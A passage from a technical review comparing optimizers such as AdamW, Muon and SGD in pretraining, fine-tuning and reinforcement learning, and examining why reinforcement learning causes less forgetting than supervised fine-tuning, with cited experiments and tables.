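AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) explains that this is a separate operation because Adam would rescale the shrinkage if it were part of the gradient. Muon works only on matrices, and developers usually leave the token embeddings and the output layer to AdamW, so a run labeled "Muon" usually uses both optimizers.

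The table uses the same learning rate (the number that multiplies each step) for all three rules, yet SGD's step is about five times as large as Muon's. If two rules produce different results at the same learning rate, the cause may therefore be the size of their steps rather than the kind of step they take. Ranganath cites benchmarking studies in which the reported gains of new optimizers shrank once the older ones were tuned as carefully.

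### Different solutions at similar error

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimizer affects which solution training finds and also limits what a network can learn. The architecture sets which functions the network can represent, but training can reach only some of them, and the optimizer helps determine which. This matters most for large pretrained models, because developers can no longer easily change their architecture.

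In one of their small experiments with handwritten digits, a network learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. Each optimizer started from the same weights and was tuned separately. The network trained with Shampoo ended with the lowest average error across the three versions because it forgot less of the earlier ones. Its internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions.

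A second experiment trained networks on the digits two at a time. The Adam-trained network was accurate only on the last pair, while the Shampoo-trained one kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

An optimizer can also favor solutions in which most weights are close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's current size, so small weights barely move. In the earlier two-weight example, starting from (1, 0.1) with very small steps, gradient descent ends at (1.76, 1.62), while multiplying each gradient by the size of its weight leads to (3.09, 0.95). Both solutions have zero loss.

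Pascanu and colleagues call these examples something like thought experiments, and acknowledge that reparameterizing a model can often have the same effect as changing its optimizer. Their digit networks also started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model starts close to a good solution, so the optimizer may have less influence on the result.

Forgetting is a difference in performance. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, looked for differences between models that perform about equally well. They trained four kinds of network to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, using SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the 12 combinations. With 13 runs per combination, 59 of the 66 pairings showed no statistically detectable difference in average error. (That is weaker than showing equality. When the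 researchers tested for equality directly, 45 pairings passed at a tolerance of 0.010, on errors of about 0.58, and none passed at 0.001.)

The researchers then gave the three optimizers identical starting weights and identical batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from two different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as predictions from repeated runs of either one. The predictions from different optimizers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the models' error levels differed by less than 0.7% of that error. Portfolios built from the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns, but their turnover differed by up to 58%.

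The one exception was the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, where switching between Adam and Muon changed the predictions no more than repeating the run did. Stock volatility is also so noisy that linear regression did about as well as the neural networks, so the data only weakly constrain the function a network learns. The study is strong evidence that different optimizers can produce models with similar error but different predictions, but it is a poor guide to the size of that effect in language models.

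Language models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in ability. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web text, code and mathematics, and different weights suit each source best. A model can reach a given average loss with weights that lie between these optima, or with weights that are close to all of them. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that the second kind of solution does better on a new source.

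One method takes several small steps from the current weights, each using data from one source, then passes the total movement to an optimizer such as AdamW as if it were the gradient. This favors weights at which the sources' gradients point in similar directions. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the standard version, but its accuracy was 15% higher on grade-school math problems, 8% higher on harder math and 4% higher on a coding test.

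Nexus changes the input to AdamW's formula but not the formula itself. The result shows that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in important abilities, and that a training procedure can take advantage of this. It doesn't measure how much models trained with Adam and Muon would differ.

### Muon and Adam in fine-tuning

Qu and colleagues tested two 561-million-parameter models, and each did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pretrain it. They think a mismatch hurts because of structure that pretraining leaves in the weights. Muon's steps act more evenly across directions than AdamW's, and so do the weight matrices it trains. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, measured this in GPT-2-small with stable rank, which is high when a matrix has similar strength in many directions. Stable rank averaged 115 after pretraining with Muon and 66 after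 AdamW. Fine-tuning steps suited to one structure may damage knowledge stored in the other.

If so, limiting the changes should help. Qu and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the 561-million-parameter models, it shrank the mismatch gap by 39% after Muon pretraining and by 78% after Adam pretraining.

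They also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on each of three datasets. They swept the learning rate for every method and task and averaged the results over three seeds. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Math | Code | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 61.7 | 35.6 | 67.5 |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4 | 34.4 | 67.6 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 27.9 | 67.4 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

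LoRA removed the 4.3-point gap in math, but about half of the reduction came from Adam getting worse. In code, both optimizers did much worse with LoRA. LoRA narrows the gap partly by limiting what either optimizer can do. Raising the rank loosens this limit, and at high ranks Muon's math score fell while Adam's kept improving.

Training on math also caused some forgetting. The original model averaged 63.5% on five commonsense tests. After all its weights were trained on math, it averaged 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon. The Muon-trained model had also learned less math, so its larger drop can't be explained by more learning.

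Liu and colleagues dealt with unequal progress more directly. They pretrained GPT-2-small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned each model on math, instruction following and code. For each fine-tuning optimizer, they collected checkpoints from a range of learning rates and plotted how much each had learned against how much it had forgotten. At a given level of learning, the model fine-tuned with its pretraining optimizer always forgot least. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more. On Llama 2-7B, AdamW again gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than Muon.

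This way of comparing runs also changes the conclusion about LoRA, which has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues could reproduce that result by comparing the methods only at the learning rate where each learned most. Across the full range of rates, though, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning was often enough to produce one.

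Another experiment tested what models learn under each optimizer. The training data mixed ordinary text with sequences of shuffled tokens, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. Given 128 tokens, the model had to reproduce the next eight.

| Optimizer | Ordinary text recalled | Shuffled text recalled | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.44 |
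| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.31 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with Muon tend to memorize before they have fully learned the patterns in the data. The training losses differ widely, so the Muon model's better recall of shuffled text may only mean that its training had got further. But that would not explain why it recalled less of the ordinary text, which is better evidence that the models had learned different things.

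*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger experiment, in which switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning did much less harm. The researchers mixed Muon and AdamW by choosing between them at random at every step. They used seven mixtures in pretraining and seven in fine-tuning, which gave 49 combinations, and did three fine-tuning runs of a 1.2-billion-parameter model for each. They then compared each combination's average benchmark score with the score predicted from the separate effects of its two mixtures. If matching helped, the matched combinations should have scored clearly above the prediction. Models trained with AdamW throughout scored 0.2 points below it and those trained with Muon throughout scored 0.2 points above it, differences no larger than the noise between seeds.

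They also showed that the choice of learning rate can make matching optimizers look beneficial. When they continued training on the original pretraining data, matched optimizers did better if all 49 combinations used the same learning rate, but not if each used its best rate. Matching reduced forgetting during fine-tuning, but they measured this at only one learning rate, which was half the best rate for the models pretrained only with Muon. Part of that effect could therefore also come from the choice of learning rate.

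Their results with more pretraining data look less favorable to their conclusion that developers can choose the two optimizers largely independently.

| Pretraining data | Pretrained with | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion tokens | AdamW | 15.8 | 17.2 | 1.4 |
| 24 billion tokens | Muon | 17.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| 193 billion tokens | AdamW | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
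| 193 billion tokens | Muon | 24.7 | 27.6 | 2.9 |

After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, Muon's lead over AdamW in fine-tuning hardly depends on which optimizer was used to pretrain the model. After 193 billion, the lead is 3.0 points larger for the Muon-pretrained model than for the AdamW-pretrained one, and the standard deviations between seeds are at most 0.4. A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers would produce this pattern, although each measurement of the lead comes from a single pretrained model. Even so, the AdamW-pretrained model scores almost as well when fine-tuned with Muon as with AdamW.

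The fine-tuning data may also matter. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on a broad mixture of instructions, Muon scored 41.2 on average and AdamW scored 38.2. Muon also did slightly better on GSM8K, the math test on which Qu and colleagues had found it 4.3 points behind after training on math alone. Tuning could also explain the reversal, because Zhao and colleagues scaled Muon's steps to the typical size of AdamW's and used one learning rate for both, while Qu and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately.

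### Reinforcement learning and preference training

SGD has a poor record in pretraining transformers, but it does surprisingly well in reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on math problems with GRPO. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six tests after training with SGD and 69.5% after training with AdamW. AdamW changed about 9% of the model's weights by more than a small threshold, while SGD changed about 0.01%.

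The researchers think rounding explains much of this contrast. The models store weights at low precision, so rounding erases very small changes to them. Unlike SGD, Adam enlarges small gradients enough for many of these changes to survive.

The experiment tested five learning rates for SGD, from 0.001 to 10, but only the usual one millionth for AdamW. It therefore shows that SGD can match a standard AdamW recipe, but not that it beats a well-tuned one. It also leaves open whether two models with such different weight changes behave alike outside math and code.

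Results for Muon in reinforcement learning conflict. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports that Muon failed in all eight combinations of two training methods, two Qwen3 models and two math datasets, with accuracy staying near zero. The paper attributes the failures to noisy gradients in reinforcement learning, because Muon raises the noisy directions to the same strength as the informative ones.

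Zhao and colleagues trained the same two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and found no collapse. They tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and ran three seeds. On a standard set of 500 math problems, the smaller model improved from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and to 78.2% with Muon. So noisy gradients alone can't be enough to make Muon fail. Differences in step size or implementation probably contributed to the earlier collapse.

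The importance of step size is clearest in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to do household tasks in a simulated environment. With one training method, a half-billion-parameter model succeeded 29.0% of the time late in training with AdamW and 54.6% with Muon at a high learning rate. But Muon's steps were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain disappeared when the researchers scaled them down to the same size.

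AdamW did not get the same benefit from larger steps. At five times its usual learning rate, the model lost almost all of its success. Muon's advantage may therefore be that it can take large steps without failing, in which case it would reach much the same policy faster. Results from a three-billion-parameter model are consistent with this explanation. When Ruan and colleagues tuned AdamW, its average success over the whole run rose from 0.792 to 0.853, almost equal to Muon's 0.856.

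Forgetting also seems to depend more on how far the policy moved than on which optimizer was used. Zhao and colleagues found that, at a fixed learning rate, AdamW generally produced a larger KL divergence from the starting policy than Muon. When each optimizer ran at its best learning rate, the one that produced the smaller divergence preserved more performance on unrelated tests in all four models they trained. However, most of these differences in forgetting were within the noise between seeds.

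*Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) compares optimizers for preference training, using DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The average score over six benchmarks was 57.6 with AdamW, 59.6 with Muon and 61.1 with the paper's modified Muon. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the benchmark closest to an alignment trait. On it, Muon and the modified version differed by 0.02 points, with a spread of about 1.6 points for Muon alone.

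We can't tell from a higher benchmark average whether the models had fitted the preference data equally well. Scores for accuracy and forgetting also don't predict whether a model will flatter its users or refuse a harmful request, so experiments need to test those traits separately.

### The style of the Kimi models

Moonshot AI's Kimi models have a reputation for writing differently from Llama and Claude, which could come from differences in training data, architecture, post-training or the optimizer. Some users online attribute part of the difference to the Muon optimizer. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, as Qu and colleagues note, but it also put a lot of effort into selecting training data.

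Comparing more models from different companies would help only a little, because each developer also has its own data and post-training. GLM-4.5, from another Chinese developer, also used Muon, so a style that comes from Muon should appear there as well. *On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring models whose developers have disclosed the optimizer all use AdamW, Muon or a Muon variant, with AdamW in the minority.

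A proper test would pretrain two models on the same data with different optimizers, put both through identical post-training, and ask readers who don't know which is which to compare the answers. Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter models nearly meet these requirements. With the larger dataset, however, the Muon version reached a pretraining loss of 2.74 and the AdamW version 2.80, so experimenters would first have to match their losses.

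## Experiments that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can use the same update rule and still produce different models. The best-documented difference is how much a model forgets while learning a new task. The score on the new task doesn't measure old abilities, so models with equal scores can differ widely in how much of those abilities they have kept.

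### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues measured this difference in experiments whose results don't depend on their theorem about KL-minimal policies. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts with correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry.

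Six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following, measured forgetting in Qwen. For the robot model, the test was opening and closing drawers.

Comparing the methods at a single learning rate can mislead, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on new tasks and performance on old ones. In the Qwen experiments, both methods used AdamW with overlapping ranges of learning rates.

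At equal accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their old abilities than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tests hardly changed as the model learned. With supervised fine-tuning, even small gains in math came with a sharp loss of old abilities, while in chemistry and tool use the losses were modest at first and grew quickly as accuracy rose. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry gave much the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning at those sizes.

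Test scores can exaggerate forgetting, because a model that has only learned a new answer format may score poorly. To check for this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using models with similar accuracy on the new task. Their similarity measure equals 1 when two models represent the relationships between the paragraphs identically. The reinforcement learning model's similarity to the starting model was 0.94, and the supervised model's was 0.56.

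### A toy task and a law of forgetting

Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. A network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained a three-layer network on this task and on FashionMNIST, which involves classifying pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

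Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Supervised fine-tuning needed specific labels, so the researchers chose them arbitrarily. In one version, they labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

Here is a made-up example of two networks that learn parity equally well, showing their probabilities for a picture of an even digit.

| | Before training | Network A | Network B |
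|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0 | 16% | 19.8% | 98% |
| Each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 16% | 19.8% | 0.25% |
| Each odd label | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a correct answer | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.43 | 2.97 |

The last row gives KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the trained one. It is large for Network B because B almost never outputs four labels that the starting network often output.

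Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task, predicts forgetting on the old one. They call this an empirical forgetting law. In the toy task, with about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Two arbitrary labelings led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their points fell on the same curve. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse, with R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. (The KL-minimal theorem uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀), which reached 0.93.)

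The fit was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates of accuracy and divergence. They have no mechanism to explain why a larger divergence on one task should damage performance on another. In the toy task, though, the updates that changed the policy most also tended to point in directions that worsened performance on the clothing task.

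### Which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own current answers, and it can make wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by testing two more methods on the chemistry task. 1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO, a preference method, trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the model.

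| Source of answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also makes wrong answers less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed outside data | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The source of the answers caused the difference. This comparison covers only one task and one model, but it undermines the usual distinction between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, because 1–0 Reinforce is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated at every step.

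In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven image-question tasks in sequence. On average, accuracy on a task ended 10.4 points below its peak with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the final average accuracy, but it made training so unstable that they had to restart some runs.

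GRPO may protect old abilities by skipping prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, since those answers have advantages of zero. Supervised fine-tuning keeps training the model toward the reference answer, even when the model already answers correctly or has little chance of learning to.

Their evidence for this is indirect, and they call the explanation "empirically motivated instead of formally proven". When they dropped the prompts on which the model had never earned a reward, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If GRPO was already skipping those prompts, dropping them should have made little difference, at least early in training. The comparison is also uneven, because supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times higher and learned more on some tasks. On questions about medical images, supervised fine-tuning finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%.

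1–0 Reinforce is a useful test of this explanation because it still trains on prompts that the model has mastered. If all the sampled answers are correct, it pushes up the probability of each one. But answers are sampled in proportion to their current probability, so these pushes cancel out on average and leave the policy unchanged. On-policy sampling therefore provides much of the restraint that Lai and colleagues attribute to zero advantages, which makes the two explanations more similar than they seem.

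In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. The table below gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows the accuracy gained on the new task, then the average accuracy lost on other tasks, in percentage points.

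| New task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 gained, 27.8 lost | 17.8 gained, 7.7 lost | 18.4 gained, 3.4 lost |
| General knowledge | 11.1 gained, 38.5 lost | 8.6 gained, none lost | 14.6 gained, none lost |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 gained, 36.4 lost | 7.5 gained, none lost | 60.4 gained, none lost |

Chen and colleagues conclude that advantages mainly affect how much a model learns, while on-policy data prevents forgetting. The general-knowledge results support this well. On the puzzles, REINFORCE learned so little that its lack of forgetting is weak evidence for the conclusion. On instruction following, REINFORCE learned about as much as GRPO but forgot more than twice as much, so advantages may also help prevent forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

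The experiments also varied when the training answers were generated. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had generated once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Having the model generate new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the prompts) removed most of it. Avoiding most of the forgetting therefore required updating the answers during training, but not at every step.

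Reinforcement learning protects old knowledge only up to a point. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. A simplified version of reinforcement learning moved the second curve toward its target and left the first nearly intact. When they put the target farther away, the first curve began to degrade.

### Where the forgetting law fails

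Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence, and their results fit the law less well. Across all the models, methods and tasks they checked, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

| New task | Training data | KL divergence from the start | Average accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Starting model's answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
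| General knowledge | Larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | Current model's answers (GRPO) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Starting model's answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Larger model's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Current model's answers (GRPO) | 34.9 | 0.9 |

On each task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and caused the least forgetting, as the law predicts. But GRPO on the puzzles caused far less forgetting than either supervised run on general knowledge, even though its divergence, 34.9, was several times as large. The relationship between divergence and forgetting evidently differs from task to task.

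For now, the law is also a poor guide to which of two supervised runs on the same task will forget more, although it separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well. Chen and colleagues compared the two supervised datasets on three tasks and two models, and in four of the six comparisons, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of these reversals could be noise.

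### Supervised training on the closest correct labels

If staying close to the starting policy is what matters, supervised fine-tuning should do well when its labels are as close as possible to what the model would have produced. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on ParityMNIST with what they call an oracle. For each image, they sampled training labels from the correct distribution closest to the starting policy, which is the starting policy with the wrong labels filtered out. In the example above, this distribution gives every even label a probability of 20%.

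Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning makes already likely outputs even more likely (the rich-get-richer effect), while the oracle labels keep their original proportions.

In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a new network on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning. The student matched its teacher on both tasks, within noise. Chen and colleagues similarly used supervised fine-tuning to train language models on answers saved from a GRPO run. These models learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained with GRPO.

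These results count against the update rule as the explanation for the gap, but they support optimizer dynamics in the wider sense, which includes sampling. Networks A and B earn the same parity reward, so the reward can't determine which one training favors. On-policy sampling favors networks like A. A supervised loss that labels every even digit 0 favors B, because the loss is lower for B. The choice of labels in supervised fine-tuning thus plays the role that sampling plays in reinforcement learning. The oracle leads to a better choice than either, but constructing it requires the starting model's probabilities.

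The oracle result does not transfer easily to language models. Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers sampled from the starting model, which come from nearly the same kind of oracle distribution, yet this training caused severe forgetting. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on instruction following, it led to a KL divergence of 52.4, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

The likely cause is that the dataset is small compared with the number of possible answers. ParityMNIST has only ten labels, so samples from many similar images approximate the whole distribution well. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, but Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt. Training repeatedly on those five makes them much more likely than they are under the oracle distribution. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the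 new task, even after ten epochs. A good target distribution is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting when training can overshoot it.

### Sparse weight updates and rounding

Another possible explanation for the difference in forgetting is that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO), but only 6% to 15% were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning. When they repeated a run and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

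One study concluded that weights stay unchanged mainly when the training data is close to what the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity of the updates to rounding in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they trained the models in the more precise float32 format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. Sparse updates therefore can't be what protects old abilities.

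Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why most bfloat16 weights stay the same at each step of reinforcement learning. A bfloat16 weight changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight's size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, Adam usually moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, or about 1/26 of the change needed. In their GRPO runs, about 99% of weights had nonzero gradients, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values didn't change at each step.

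Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in float32, where small steps can add up until the bfloat16 value changes, so sparsity falls over a longer run. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful test for unchanged weights and found that 36% to 92% stayed the same after complete reinforcement learning runs, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate for reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. Part of the difference between the methods therefore comes from reinforcement learning's smaller learning rates. Developers have a reason to keep these rates small, since GRPO became unstable at rates above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests.

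Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because the weight changes also occur in consistent places. They compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained weights, and it disappeared when they rotated the weight matrices in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged.

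Rounding could produce some of this overlap too. Small weights need smaller updates to change visibly, and all five runs began with the same small weights. Rotating a matrix changes the sizes of its individual weights, so rotation would also remove an overlap caused by rounding. Comparing float32 weight changes, adjusted for each weight's size, would be a better test.

The update rule also affects sparsity, since SGD changes far fewer weights than AdamW in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues removed parts of AdamW one at a time on Qwen3-8B. Removing momentum left 86% of weights unchanged, while removing the separate scaling of each weight left 99.99% unchanged. AdamW therefore changes so many weights because of this scaling.

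### A nearly rank-one path

The rank of a weight change is the number of independent directions it contains. In a rank-one change, every row of the matrix is a multiple of the same row. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) and Shenfeld and colleagues both found that reinforcement learning makes weight changes of full or nearly full rank.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split each matrix's total change into its independent directions, kept only the largest, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the starting model. On average, the resulting model reached over 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. The results are compatible because rank counts every direction, however small. For example, a change with strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions has rank two, but the second direction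 may hardly matter.

Cai and colleagues say the rank-one model recovers over 99% of the gains, but their measure doesn't support a claim that strong. For example, if training raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the rank-one model scores 79.2%, it has 99% of the trained model's accuracy but only 92% of the gain.

Cai and colleagues also report that the main direction changes almost linearly during training. Their evidence includes an average R² of 0.914 for predicting a checkpoint's accuracy from this direction. This is weak evidence, because each direction has thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints, so a close fit is easy to get. A better test is whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. Extrapolating from early checkpoints let them speed up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning performance.

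A nearly straight path is surprising because individual reinforcement learning steps are so noisy. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of earlier ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. A small consistent signal could still produce a straight path if the noise mostly cancels over many steps.

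In Cai and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's answers) showed neither the rank-one pattern nor the linear path, but both methods also changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Researchers would have to compare runs that moved the weights equally far to find out whether the pattern is specific to reinforcement learning or common to small weight changes.

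## Control experiments with a random reward or no gradient

Control experiments can test how much of a result came from the reward and how much from abilities the starting model already nearly had, which comparing two training methods doesn't show. One kind replaces the reward with a coin toss. Another keeps the correct reward but searches for better weights at random instead of following a gradient.

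### Training on coin tosses

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, sampling 16 answers per problem and varying only the reward rule. The random rule gave each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1, regardless of content. On the 500 test problems in MATH-500, the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Answers that earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
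|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer with its result in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the model's pretraining. The four reward rules that did not check correctness changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

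Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers and then predict the output, since it can't run the code. Before training, it did this on 65% of the test problems and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. After 150 steps, the model solved 78 more problems than before, and problems where it had switched from words to code accounted for 64 of that net gain. Without this training, making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points.

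Writing code would not help the other models. The Llama models never wrote code, and one OLMo 2 model wrote it 98% of the time but did better without it.

### How clipping could favor likely answers

Under random rewards, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability should cancel out over many samples. The rich-get-richer effect doesn't apply here because it requires some answers to have lower average rewards than others. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping, a part of GRPO's loss, prevents the pushes from canceling.

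GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers before sampling new ones. Clipping discourages the policy from moving too far during those steps. For each token, let r be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let A be the answer's advantage. Training maximizes

min(r·A, clip(r)·A),

where clip(r) is r limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

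Suppose A is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a token's ratio r has risen to 1.3. If A is +1, the formula gives 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero and the token isn't pushed up. If A is −1, the formula gives −1.3, which still depends on r, so the token gets the full push down. On average, the token's probability falls. By the same reasoning, a token whose ratio has dropped below 0.8 is pushed up on average. Between the two limits, the pushes cancel on average.

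The width of this range depends on the token's starting probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, so a small chance increase is enough to trigger the downward push. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down but still pushes it up if its probability falls below 0.68. Clipping therefore tends to favor tokens that are already likely, which for Qwen include the ones that begin a piece of code.

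Clipping is part of the implemented objective, so under this explanation, the gain is a side effect of the loss. The starting model determines which behavior benefits.

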